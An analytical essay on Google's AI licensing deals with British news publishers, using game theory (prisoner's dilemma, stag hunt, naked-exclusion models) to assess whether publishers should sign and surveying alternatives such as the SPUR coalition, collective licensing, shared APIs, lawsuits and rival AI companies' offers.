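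Google has gone further than that with its contribution pilot, a trial of paying for material in AI answers, which The Information called a "further shift" towards payment. In December, Buttle had argued for a real marketplace in which publishers would set prices and Google would pay each time it used their work. The pilot roughly matches the pay-per-use part of that proposal, but Google sets the price. Critics quoted in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) consider the pilot a legal fig leaf. They may be right about the motive, but if Google pays for grounding in a hundred cases, it will find it harder to tell a regulator that grounding has no price.

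### Will Google stop paying once it has won?

An adviser to large publishers told Ponsford that Google could have completely won the consumer AI market within two years, and that "as soon as that happens it doesn't have to pay publishers anything". On this view, Google pays because it still has competitors, and publishers will have no alternative to Google once everyone uses its AI.

The history of Showcase counts against this. Google already dominated search when it started paying for news, and governments wanted it to pay in large part because of that dominance. The CMA's rule also rests on it. If Google won consumer AI as well, it would probably face more demands for payment. The adviser has a better point about price. By 2028 publishers may have lost so many readers that they would accept much less, and Google would have trained on two more years of their articles.

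Three things will affect how long Google keeps paying:

| | Google keeps paying if | Google can stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | they keep buying news, or start demanding exclusive rights | they stop paying too |
| Law | regulators require payment, or many publishers opt out | Britain permits free training and the CMA leaves payment alone |
| Fresh reporting | publishers have stories Google can't get elsewhere | enough good news remains free to use |

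Competition from other AI companies is the weakest of these reasons. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp, owner of the Times and the Sun, $250m over five years, according to Digiday's *News Corp explores multi-LLM licensing playbook*. That is $50m a year, the same as the rumoured value of Google's own deal with News Corp in 2021. The consultancy FT Strategies lists Meta as having relationships with Reuters, CNN and Le Figaro, among others. But these licences are usually non-exclusive. A newspaper that sells its articles to OpenAI can sell them to Google too, so Google doesn't lose them by offering less. Rivals' deals matter more as a price that publishers and regulators can cite. Ponsford reported that one rival, Anthropic, had signed no licensing deals by August.

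The law has moved in publishers' favour in Britain, though not decisively. Responding to a government consultation, Google (2025) asked for one copyright exception that would let companies train AI on any work unless its owner had opted out, and another for commercial research. By March 2026 the government no longer preferred a broad training exception with an opt-out, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). Google's lobbyists now argue that strict British rules would achieve little, because American companies can train on the same material in the United States without a licence. Complete Music Update (2026) notes that the creative industries reject this reading of American law. If Google is right, though, British copyright gives publishers little power over training, so their power over grounding matters more. If the CMA then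 required fair payment, which it may consider from June 2027, that would do more to keep Google paying than any change to copyright.

Google will need fresh reporting however many competitors it has, but it doesn't need every newspaper's report of the same event. For next summer's hosepipe ban, one report is enough, and the water company publishes its own. A newspaper that breaks stories or keeps them behind a paywall will have something to sell Google in 2028, but one that mainly rewrites other outlets' reporting could lose its fee without Google's answers getting noticeably worse.

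Google is therefore more likely to pay fewer publishers, or pay them less, than to stop altogether. It dropped 24 publishers in Australia and kept more than 50, and it could do the same in Britain even if the law doesn't change. For now Google is still expanding its pilot, which Erickson expected to grow in both 2026 and 2027. The first real test of whether Google will keep paying in Britain will probably come at the end of 2027, when the Guardian's contract should be due for renewal.

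## Are publishers really in a prisoner's dilemma?

If many publishers had refused by the time Google's first British contracts came up for renewal, Google would probably have to offer more. But each publisher would rather let others refuse, which is why people in the industry call the deals a prisoner's dilemma. On the reported terms, signing does look like the best choice for most individual publishers. It is much less certain that they would all be better off if they all refused. If they wouldn't be, the deals are not a prisoner's dilemma, and Google's offer is poor but still worth taking.

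### Two prisoners and two newspapers

In Ponsford's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two accused conspirators receive separate offers. If both stay silent, each might serve one year. If both testify, each serves two. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does. Testifying reduces the sentence from one year to none if the other stays silent, and from three years to two if the other testifies. So both testify and serve two years each, though they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

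Google's deals put publishers in a prisoner's dilemma only if signing is better for each publisher whatever the others do and if all of them are worse off when all sign than when all refuse. The table gives an invented example with two newspapers in which both conditions hold. Each figure is in £m a year and combines Google's fee with what the newspaper earns from readers who still reach its site.

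| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| **A signs** | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B refuses, A gets £7m by signing and £6m by refusing. If B signs, A gets £3m by signing and £1m by refusing. A therefore does better by signing in both cases, and so does B. But when both sign, they get £3m each, and they would have got £6m each if both had refused.

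Even if the two newspapers met and promised each other to refuse, each would still gain £1m by breaking the promise. They would need a penalty to hold them to it. A fine of more than £2m for signing would make refusing the better choice for each newspaper, whatever the other did.

### When a promise is enough

Suppose that a newspaper that signs alone gets only £5m instead of £7m, and everything else stays the same.

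| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| **A signs** | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A now does better by refusing if it expects B to refuse, but it should still sign if it expects B to sign. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both newspapers would prefer to refuse together, but each doubts that the other will refuse.

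Each newspaper needs to be quite confident that the other will refuse. If A thinks there is an even chance that B will refuse, refusing is worth £3.5m to A on average and signing is worth £4m. Refusing is worth more only if A puts the chance above two in three. But if both promised to refuse and each believed the other, they would solve the problem without any fine, since neither would gain by breaking the promise.

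The adviser who used the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" to Ponsford justified it by saying "your competitors have already caved." That reason fits a breakdown of trust at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because in both tables a newspaper should sign once its competitor has. In a true prisoner's dilemma, though, it should sign even if every competitor is holding out.

To choose between the tables, we would need to know what happens to a publisher that signs while its competitors refuse. It might do very well, since Google could pay extra for the only national newspaper in its AI answers, and that newspaper would get all the links its competitors had given up. But people could also read its reporting on Google without visiting its site, while anyone who wanted the other newspapers' reporting would have to go to theirs. No British publisher has signed while its main competitors were known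 to be refusing.

### Would Google's answers get worse?

In both tables, refusing together is worth £6m to each newspaper. This assumption matters more than the lone signer's payoff. It is reasonable only if Google's answers get so much worse without the newspapers that Google pays them more, or shows fewer summaries and sends them more readers. If refusing together were worth only £2m each, both newspapers would be better off signing for £3m, and there would be no dilemma for a fine or a promise to solve.

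The CMA thinks that withdrawals would put pressure on Google. It decided to require controls for single pages and sections partly because they would let more publishers opt out, including those that could never withdraw a whole site. It said this would strengthen Google's incentives to make sure publishers benefit. In arguing against page-level controls, Google told the CMA that it had every incentive to fix systematic factual errors in its AI answers because publishers would be able to remove their content. Google was discussing accuracy, not money, but its argument makes sense only if withdrawals would hurt it.

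The effect of a newspaper's withdrawal on Google probably depends on the kind of story. Google could explain a hosepipe ban without any newspaper, but if only one reporter sat through a trial at Maidstone Crown Court, the withdrawal of that reporter's newspaper could leave Google without a source for it. Most newspapers publish both kinds of story. Google would still have a large supply of British news if every commercial publisher left but the BBC stayed.

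Google could measure this by leaving British newspapers out of its AI answers for a random sample of searches, then checking how many answers became wrong or out of date. It has already run a related randomised experiment on how AI Overviews affect clicks to publishers' sites. The CMA cited the result in its January proposal but removed the percentage from the published version. That figure would help publishers estimate what they would gain if the summaries disappeared, but they would still have to guess how many would disappear if they all refused.

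### Twenty publishers

With more publishers, each one's refusal matters less. Suppose that Britain has 20 large publishers and that Google's answers remain good enough until eight of them withdraw, at which point Google offers every publisher better terms. A publisher's own refusal then makes a difference only if exactly seven others refuse. If fewer do, it gives up the fee for nothing. If eight or more do, it could have taken the fee and still been offered the better terms.

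If exactly eight publishers refused to sign, their refusal could last, because each would know that signing would end the pressure on Google. But every publisher would prefer to be one of the 12 that signed.

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, studied how a monopolist could exploit this by getting its customers to promise not to buy from a rival. Sceptics had argued that the monopolist couldn't afford to, because customers lose more from monopoly prices than it gains, and would want full compensation. The three economists replied that a customer whose signature makes no difference doesn't need compensating. In their example there are 100 customers, and a rival needs at least 15 of them to operate efficiently. Once 86 have signed, only 14 remain, so the rival stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign expects to pay monopoly prices anyway, and so has nothing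 to lose by signing too.

But if every customer expects the others to refuse, they all refuse and the rival enters. The example is therefore a stag hunt with 100 hunters, although people often use it to explain prisoner's dilemmas.

### One at a time

The monopolist may do even better by approaching customers one at a time. In a second example, it needs 90 of the 100 customers to sign. Each customer loses 14 from monopoly prices, while the monopolist gains 10 per customer. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would gain from all 100.

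Suppose, though, that the monopolist has already paid 70 of the customers. It needs 20 of the remaining 30, which would cost at most 280, and it would gain 300 from those 30, so it would go ahead. The next customer can't stop it by refusing, and might as well sign for nothing. The first 70 can work this out too, so they also sign for nothing. The monopolist ends up paying no compensation because everyone can see that it would be willing to pay if necessary.

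The same trick works on the two newspapers in the stag hunt. Google offers A the ordinary terms and demands a final answer. If A refuses, Google can offer B an extra £1.1m. B would then get £6.1m by signing and £6m by refusing, so it would sign and leave A with £1m. A expects this, so it signs. B then signs on the ordinary terms too, since £3m is better than £1m. Google signs both newspapers without paying the extra £1.1m, as long as A believed it would have paid.

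An experiment supports the general idea. In *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014), sellers who approached buyers one at a time shut out the rival significantly more often than sellers who approached them all at once.

Ponsford's adviser also described Google's strategy as "divide and rule". The Guardian's deal became public ten months before Reach's, which is consistent with that strategy, and the reported take-it-or-leave-it terms would help it work. But companies often start a pilot with a few well-known partners for more ordinary reasons, so the dates alone don't show that Google planned to divide publishers.

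*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) found the same problem in many other kinds of deal, including the "yellow dog" contract, in which a worker promises an employer not to join a union. In each case, one party makes offers to many others, and every acceptance harms those who hold out. That party needs to offer each person only slightly more than they would get by refusing while everyone else accepts, which may be very little. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a newspaper that signs alone gains £1m and costs the other newspaper £5m, but has no reason to take that loss into account.

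Segal concludes that such deals tend to be more common than is best for all the parties combined, including the one making the offers. The two newspapers lose £6m between them when both sign, so if Google gained more than £6m, the deals would increase the parties' combined gain while leaving both newspapers poorer. That total excludes effects on people outside the contracts, such as readers.

### Where newspapers differ from the customers in the model

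Nobody has reported that Google's contracts forbid publishers from selling their articles to OpenAI or anyone else. Signing with Google therefore doesn't shut out a rival, as it does in the 1991 model. The harm to other publishers would have to come from each deal giving Google another source, which would make the publishers that refuse easier to replace. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

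The model also depends on a threshold. In a reply to critics, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that exclusion works only "under certain limited conditions", one of which is that firms need a minimum scale. Google's answers may have no such threshold. If the answers get slightly worse with each newspaper that leaves, each refusal alone puts a little pressure on Google, and publishers have less need to wait for each other.

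A more awkward difference is that publishers can talk to each other. Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion unlikely when customers could communicate easily. *Naked Exclusion*, a 2009 experiment by Landeo and Spier named after the original paper, largely supports this. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, communication made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. The buyers' promises weren't even binding, according to an earlier version of the study. But among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely when the seller could offer them different terms.

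British publishers often talk to each other at conferences and through trade bodies, and in May about 80 large publishers attended a closed-door briefing with Google's search executives, according to Digiday. Yet many British publishers publicly agree to bargain together and then sign alone. If distrust were the only obstacle, so much contact should have helped. Perhaps signing is better for each publisher whatever the rest do, in which case the dilemma is genuine. Or publishers may privately doubt that refusing together would achieve much. They may also still distrust each other because offers are confidential and they can't tell who has already signed.

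### How the reported terms change the payoffs

Google can turn a trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to withdraw money it already pays. Suppose each newspaper in the stag hunt would lose a £1m News Showcase fee if it refused the AI deal. Refusing together would then be worth £5m to each newspaper, the same as signing alone. If each stood to lose more than £1m, signing would be the better choice whatever the other did.

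Google would also never have to carry out the threat if it persuaded every publisher to sign. But it is still uncertain whether Google has made the threat, and the CMA has ruled out the other obvious one, a lower place in ordinary search results.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, a publisher should sign a deal regardless of what it believes the others will do, so secrecy matters much less than in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, a publisher should refuse only if it is fairly sure that the others are refusing too, and non-disclosure agreements make this very hard to check. Mediahuis had joined SPUR, the publishers' coalition, before a Belgian news site revealed that Mediahuis had a secret deal with Google. British members of the coalition might reasonably wonder whether other members have secret deals too.

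In Segal's model, a company that makes its offers in secret can never do better than one that commits to public terms, partly because it can't reassure one party about what it will offer the next. So if Google benefits from secrecy, it is probably for reasons outside the model, such as preventing publishers from comparing prices or organising.

One publisher described a 90-day exit, an option the prisoners in the dilemma don't have because they can't take back their evidence. The exit makes signing more tempting, because a publisher can take the fee now and leave if others win better terms. But it also means publishers could still refuse together after most had signed, by all giving notice on the same day. They would have to trust each other to go through with it, and Google would keep whatever its models had already learned.

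Publishers also deal with Google, and with each other, year after year, which in theory can sustain cooperation even in a true prisoner's dilemma. In the first table, a newspaper that signs alone gains £1m in the first year. If its competitor responds by signing the next year, each gets £3m a year from then on instead of £6m. The newspaper has then given up £3m a year for a one-off £1m, which is a bad trade unless it puts very little value on future income.

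But a competitor can't retaliate against a contract it doesn't know about. Among dozens of publishers, signing in retaliation hurts those that kept their word as well as the one that broke it. Some publishers may also discount the future heavily, since a publisher that isn't sure it will exist in 2029 has less reason to turn down money in 2026. Jason Kint of Digital Content Next told Ponsford that online publishing as a whole faces an existential threat in the next two years.

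### The Guardian and Reach have different dilemmas

The tables give both newspapers the same payoffs, but real publishers differ a great deal. Suppose A earns most of its money from readers and B from advertising. AI answers do little harm to A, so Google's fee is mostly extra income. The figures in this table are also invented, and B's are the same as in the stag hunt.

| | B refuses | B signs |
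|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |
| **A signs** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 7, B gets 3 |

A should sign regardless of what B does. It also prefers both signing (£7m) to both refusing (£6m), so it faces no dilemma. B would like both to refuse, but it knows that A will sign, so it signs too and ends up with half of what it would have had if both had refused. A joint promise to refuse wouldn't help B, because A doesn't want to make one. B would have to pay A more than £2m a year to refuse, which it could just afford, since A's refusal is worth £3m to B.

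This may be closer to what happened in Britain than either of the symmetrical tables. The reader-funded Guardian and Financial Times signed first, and Reach, which depends on advertising, followed. Reach may have signed because others already had, but it hasn't said so, and its falling revenue would have been reason enough.

The difference between subscription and advertising publishers also makes it harder to say who should hold out. Digiday suggests that publishers with many subscribers may be tempted to opt out of AI search, because losing some visits from Google would hurt them less. These publishers could most easily lead a refusal, but they also have the least to gain from one. Publishers that rely on advertising have more to gain, but many can't afford to opt out even briefly.

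### Why a sensible publisher signs

The major publisher that told Ponsford it planned to sign was being pragmatic, and its reasoning is better than one would expect from the complaints at industry conferences.

If a publisher refuses a deal, Google will write much the same summaries from other sources, and few of the publisher's lost readers will come back. Signing brings in money that costs almost nothing to earn and can pay for reporters. Even Kint, who is very critical of the deals, accepts that they will be hard to turn down. He thinks a new contract might pay slightly more than Showcase does, and that a publisher that sued Google instead could spend hundreds of millions on the case. He told Ponsford that he expected nearly all publishers to sign.

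The sums at stake are large compared with what publishers earn from search traffic. The CMA found that Google supplied 37% of online referrals to a group of news publishers, more than all other outside sources combined. One publisher estimated in an internal document that losing all its organic traffic (mostly unpaid visits from search) would cost it about £5m a year in advertising and subscriptions. For a publisher of that size, a fee of £2m or £3m would equal about half of what it earns from those visits, and it could keep the visits too. The pilot also offers promotion inside Google's products, which The Information called valuable at a time when publishers say search traffic has fallen by as much as half.

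Waiting also costs publishers money. The CMA may not decide whether to act on payment until June 2027, and it may decide not to. A publisher that held out until then would have gone without the fee for months. If the CMA did order Google to pay fairly, a publisher that had already signed a deal with a 90-day exit could give notice and ask for the same terms as everyone else.

A publisher can also sign its own deal without abandoning the common effort. Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google manager, thinks the deals are bad for the long-term health of the news industry, but told Ponsford that an individual deal and a collective one "are not mutually exclusive". Tobitt reported that at Press Gazette's AI Summit, where people worried about publishers breaking ranks for quick cash, Eugene Huang of Prorata said that doing both was "probably a smart move". Even an editor who cares more about British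 journalism than about profit could sign on this reasoning, because if one refusal changes nothing, its main effect is that some reporters lose their jobs.

That last step is sound for a publisher with three local titles, which has too little influence for its refusal to matter, but not for the largest publishers. If Reach had publicly refused, Google would have lost the right to use a lot of local reporting that it can't easily replace, and other publishers would have had a reason to think that refusing together was possible. In a stag hunt, that could be enough to change their decisions. A national group that says its decision makes no difference is probably underestimating its influence.

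The pragmatic publisher may also be too confident about being able to leave. A 90-day exit is easy to use in the first few months, but by the second year the fee will be paying salaries. Kint expects publishers to sign the AI deals because they can't do without their Showcase money. They may find the AI money just as hard to give up.

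## What could publishers do instead of signing alone?

In late 2026, no alternative would pay most British publishers as soon as Google's contract does. The main coalition, SPUR, writes technical standards and leaves prices to its members. The boldest proposal, a shared gateway that AI companies would pay to use, is still only an idea. Lawsuits take years, and other AI companies sign deals with few publishers. But a publisher can pursue nearly all of these alternatives while it has a deal with Google, and several are doing so.

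### A coalition whose members have Google deals

The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) coalition in February 2026. Mediahuis, the Associated Press and the French publisher CMA Media (unrelated to the regulator) later became founding members. In October, more than 40 others joined, including The Economist and ITV News (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). That took the total to more than 80 members in over 20 countries (The Straits Times, 2026, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use*).

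Small titles take part in SPUR through the Independent Community News Network, which represents 120 of them (Granger, 2026, *AI doesn't adhere to borders*). Press Gazette, which reported much of what is known about Google's British contracts, joined SPUR as an associate member in October, so it has a stake in the coalition's success.

At least two of the five original founders, the Guardian and the Financial Times, have AI deals with Google. The Associated Press supplies news to Gemini, and Mediahuis has the €40m contract whose purpose is disputed. The BBC, Sky News and the Telegraph have not announced any deal with Google.

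The SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions* describes the coalition as "not a collective licensing organisation" and promises members "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". A member can therefore sign with Google without breaking a promise, and SPUR has no penalty that could keep members to a joint refusal.

### Counting what AI companies use

SPUR's main achievement so far is its Content Telemetry Standard, a common format in which AI companies would report to publishers how they use articles. It published the first final version on 2 October. *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* (Granger, 2026) explains that, until then, news organisations had struggled to find out whether and how AI products used their work.

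The standard has five events. In the case of the Kent newspaper's report on the hosepipe ban, an AI company would tell the paper each time its system:

- retrieved the report, from the paper's website or from a stored copy
- grounded an answer in it
- cited it
- displayed an excerpt
- recorded a reader engaging with it, for instance by clicking the link

At present a newspaper's server records only visits to its site, so if an AI system fetched a report once, kept a copy and used it in a thousand answers, the paper would see one visit. David Buttle, SPUR's co-founder, who was heavily involved in the Financial Times' licensing deal with OpenAI, told the journalist Ulrike Langer that early agreements like it were not built around usage data. The publishers had to agree a price without knowing how much the buyer would use their work.

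Publishers would still have to take most of the figures on trust. They can check retrievals from their own sites, but the other four events happen inside the AI company's systems, and the company reporting them may also be paying for each use. Langer points out that even a cryptographic signature would prove only who sent a report, not whether it was true or complete. Buttle proposes writing audit rights into contracts and having specialist firms check the figures. In October SPUR set up a committee to work out how publishers could verify the reports independently, according to a vendor's press release, *FuzeBox AI Named Founding Co-Author of SPUR Coalition Technical Committee* (2026).

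Getting the reports at all is harder, as no leading AI developer had committed to sending them by July, when Langer interviewed Buttle. Three smaller companies that connect publishers with AI buyers planned to adopt the standard, and Microsoft attended a workshop on it. SPUR has since invited big technology companies to join an advisory board (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*).

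In Britain, the CMA already requires Google to supply part of this data by reporting impressions and clicks from its AI features. SPUR is asking other companies to volunteer more than the CMA has been able to obtain from Google. They might agree if, as Buttle predicts, the best journalism becomes unavailable on any other terms, but for now they can get much of it free.

Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, has signed deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta that guarantee minimum payments. In June he asked why his company should join a coalition to "be on the passenger seat and pay fees." Buttle replied that OpenAI was paying to remove a legal threat and would use Le Monde's articles with or without a contract. Even if he is right, Le Monde still has the money. It can also use SPUR's published standard without joining, so Dreyfus loses little by letting other publishers pay for the work.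 If many publishers did the same, SPUR would have less influence with AI companies.

Publishers' earlier alliances give some reason for doubt. In Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?*, Alessandro De Zanche, a former News UK executive, recalled that publishers' joint advertising ventures ended up as one sales channel among dozens. He thinks SPUR is different because it covers permission to use articles, not their price. That probably makes it easier for competitors to stay together, but it leaves each publisher to negotiate price, the hardest part, alone.

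### Could British publishers bargain as one?

Publishers could negotiate together, as Danish publishers already do through DPCMO, a joint organisation formed in 2021. It represents almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. According to the Reuters Institute, DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines covering the extracts shown in search results, but it is still arguing with Google about the final price.

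DPCMO has had much less success with AI. No Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI, and DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that OpenAI and Google, which makes Gemini, did not dispute having trained on Danish articles but would not pay. In February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. The Danish publishers have stayed together for years, which few people would predict from the prisoner's dilemma, but they have not yet been paid for AI training. A British publisher that needs money for next year's salaries might prefer to sign with Google alone.

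British publishers would also start from a weaker position, because the EU's copyright directive does not cover them. An AI company that loses Denmark's newspapers has few other sources of news in Danish, but one that loses Britain's can still find reports about Britain in English from all over the world.

A global alternative, the RSL Collective, plans to offer AI companies a blanket licence to all its members' content for a single price. Its members could withdraw particular articles or refuse particular buyers. The Reuters Institute counted about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, but the licence was not yet active. A blanket licence should help local newspapers most, because AI companies would not have to sign thousands of small contracts. It would do little for a publisher that already has its own contract allowing Google to use its articles.

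Competition law limits how far British publishers can act together. The Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, unless the agreements' benefits meet the Act's conditions for an exemption. Newspapers that agreed to set a minimum price for their articles or to boycott Google would be taking a serious legal risk. Agreeing on a common format for usage data would be much safer. Selling licences jointly can also be lawful, and newspapers have long done this for press cuttings through NLA Media Access, a company they own.

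The CMA could explain what kind of joint negotiation it would accept. It published similar guidance in 2023 for companies that cooperate on environmental goals. The government could also help set up collective licences between news organisations and AI companies, as the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, urged in January 2026 (IPPR's *Revealed* (2026)).

### Selling access through a shared gateway

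Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google manager, told Ponsford that the industry should "base its model around access, and not copyright". Publishers would jointly block AI companies' crawlers, then put their articles behind a shared API and charge the companies a subscription to use it.

If an AI company had subscribed when somebody asked its chatbot about the hosepipe ban, the chatbot would have got the Kent newspaper's report from the API, which would have recorded what it supplied. Publishers could learn from these records which articles AI companies wanted, without relying on the companies to tell them, and could use the records to set the next year's price or divide the income. This is why Chinnappa is sceptical of SPUR's plan to persuade AI companies to share usage data, although he thinks the coalition has good potential.

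However, if the AI company kept a copy of the report, the API's records would show only one request, no matter how many answers used the report. Publishers could forbid storage in the contract, but they would again need a way to check. Undercounting is less serious under a flat subscription, because the bill doesn't depend on the number of uses.

Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so a chatbot that gives the date of the ban in its own words may not infringe. Restricting access can protect the facts too, because a chatbot that can't open the article has to find the date elsewhere. For an exclusive story, there may be no other source until another outlet follows it up.

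*Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) gives the DVD as a precedent. Hollywood studios controlled the licences for the software lock on their discs, so any manufacturer that wanted its machines to play the films had to sign an agreement with them. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because programmers broke the lock in 1999 and the studios still had to go to court to stop them distributing the tool.

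Blocking AI crawlers is at least as hard. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*, concluded that "the bots are winning" from a report by TollBit, which has a commercial interest because it sells publishers a way to charge crawlers. According to a figure cited in OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient*, 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025. That file is only a request. Publishers can also use tools that refuse a connection, but disguised crawlers get past some of them. An AI company can also buy the text from a scraping service. Alex Springer, whom Abu-Fadel quotes, said that free credits from such services make content quicker to get than a licence does.

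Google poses a different problem, because a newspaper that blocked Googlebot would also disappear from ordinary search results. But since June, British publishers have been able to use the CMA's opt-out instead, along with Google-Extended to opt out of training. They could withdraw their articles from Google's AI products, stay in ordinary search and offer Google the shared API. Google already pays individual publishers for delivery through APIs, so the technology should not be an obstacle. Google would object to the price and to bargaining with many publishers at once.

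Like a joint refusal, the plan needs a large share of the industry to take part. If only a few newspapers put their articles behind the API, AI companies would use articles from the others. The IPPR found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News and Marie Claire than on the BBC, and that AI tools exclude some sources that block access. So blocking can work, but the tools still answer without the blocked sources, and users may not notice.

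Creative Commons' *Pay to Crawl Issue Brief* (2025) describes existing systems that charge crawlers by the page, by the volume of data or by subscription. Some of these systems bargain on behalf of groups of websites. Elsewhere, Creative Commons warns that such systems could become powerful gatekeepers and shut out researchers and charities. Publishers could avoid much of this exclusion by giving those users free access.

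Chinnappa's point that an individual deal and a collective one can coexist holds best for buyers other than Google. A newspaper with a Google contract could sell the same articles to OpenAI through the API, since there are no reports that Google demands exclusive rights. Google would have little reason to subscribe until its individual contracts ended. Publishers that want Google to subscribe would benefit from keeping those contracts short, or at least from including the 90-day exit.

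### Courts and Parliament

Jason Kint estimates that suing Google could cost hundreds of millions. Almost no British publisher could afford that alone. A lawsuit would also be slow. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Tobitt reported in October 2026 that the case had not reached trial. Publishers can share the cost by suing together, as Danish publishers and several groups in America have done. Those that accepted a no-sue clause may be unable to join a case against Google.

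Publishers can benefit from a court victory without all having to sue. OpenAI has signed about 20 licensing deals and faces a similar number of lawsuits, which probably encourage it to sign. Buttle told Langer that the event most likely to speed up licensing would be an American ruling that grounding AI answers in articles without permission infringes copyright. Paying for a licence would then be cheaper than losing in court. A ruling in the AI companies' favour would slow licensing, and publishers that had already signed contracts would be better off than those that hadn't.

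British copyright law is fairly favourable to publishers in principle. A company that copies whole articles in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs permission, because the exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research. Ministers no longer prefer the broad exception that Google wanted. But most leading AI companies can train abroad. Getty Images, the picture agency, dropped its claim about training during its 2025 High Court trial against Stability AI because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

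Publishers also have to know who copied their articles before they can sue or demand payment. In October 2026 the bosses of eight national newspapers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill. The bill would make bots visiting British websites declare who runs them, how to contact the operator and what they will use the content for, according to *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026). The Conservative MP Damian Hinds introduced it in June with help from the News Media Association (NMA), the newspapers' trade body. It was due for its second reading on 16 October, but bills from backbench MPs seldom become law without the government's help.

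The bill would make Chinnappa's plan easier, since a website can block a crawler that identifies itself. It would have less effect on Google, whose crawler already does so. Even if Google disclosed that Googlebot was collecting pages for both search and AI, publishers that want to appear in search would still have to allow it.

The chief executives of the Guardian and the Financial Times signed the letter. The editors of the Daily Express and the Daily Record, both owned by Reach, also signed it, the same week Reach's Google deal became public. All three British groups known to have signed with Google were therefore still willing to lobby in public with their competitors.

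### Offers from other AI companies

A publisher could sign with one of Google's rivals instead, or as well, but most have not received an offer. This was the position by late 2026:

| Company | What it offered publishers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Typically a licence for one major publisher in each country |
| Microsoft | A marketplace in which publishers could sell content |
| Amazon | A similar marketplace approach, plus some individual deals, including one with Reach |
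| Meta | Some individual deals, and new terms giving it rights over the content of publishers that use its platforms |
| Anthropic | No licensing deals as of August |

Ponsford wrote that OpenAI typically signs one major publisher per country. In Britain, however, it has deals with the Guardian, the Financial Times and News Corp, whose agreement covers the Times and the Sun. A regional newspaper group still can't count on being offered a deal. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) thinks big licensing deals are slowing down while AI companies begin to pay for content that appears in answers. Payment by use might reach more publishers but wouldn't guarantee them any income.

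Existing deals with other AI companies can be as broad as Google's. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Perplexity, licensed its journalism to Amazon in May 2025. Amazon can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its models on the articles. The newspaper objects to unpaid use but will evidently accept training if it is paid enough.

Meta's new terms are much worse than Google's, based on what is public about each. In October Meta gave notice that it would claim rights to scrape and reuse content from any publisher that uses Facebook or Instagram, including articles the publisher had never posted there. Publishers had to accept the terms or leave the platforms. After they protested, Meta moved the deadline from 30 October to 20 November. The NMA's chief executive, Theo Bamber, said Meta was "holding news publishers over a barrel" (Brooker, 2026, *Meta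 'holding publishers over a barrel', says News Media Association chief*).

Some small titles, including the Norwegian local paper Fjell-Ljom, said they would leave. Norwegian media companies won a first court victory, which meant a court would review the terms before they took effect. The CMA opened an investigation into whether the terms could unfairly harm publishers.

The dispute with Meta resembles the one over Google's search crawler before June. In both cases, publishers had to give up control over how AI used their content to stay on a platform that brought them readers. The CMA has ended that arrangement for Google, but its publisher rule does not apply to Meta. British publishers seem to have acted together faster this time, perhaps because Meta sent them all the same terms with the same deadline. Google approaches publishers individually and pays them, which gives each one a reason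 to keep quiet.

### How long will Google keep sending readers?

All these alternatives would be easier for a publisher that depended less on Google. Opinions differ on how quickly publishers need to change. Buttle argued in October that Google would send them a useful amount of traffic for years, and that they should use the time to build businesses less dependent on it. Chinnappa believes that the era of traffic is over and that publishers have not realised it.

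Buttle relies partly on a survey that his consultancy ran with Ipsos for the AOP. The survey showed people different kinds of search for the topics that matter most to British publishers and asked whether they would click on at least one news or media link.

| Type of search | Would click on a news or media link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Google search, without an AI summary | 41% |
| Google's AI Mode | 37% |
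| ChatGPT | 26% |

The gap in predicted clicks between ordinary search and AI Mode is suspiciously small. People are poor at predicting their own clicks, and Agarwal and Sen, who recorded what searchers did, found that AI Overviews alone cut clicks by about 40%. The gap between AI Mode and ChatGPT is more believable, since any tendency to overstate clicking should affect both answers. If that gap is right, publishers would get more readers if Google won the AI market than if ChatGPT did, but Google would also have more power over them.

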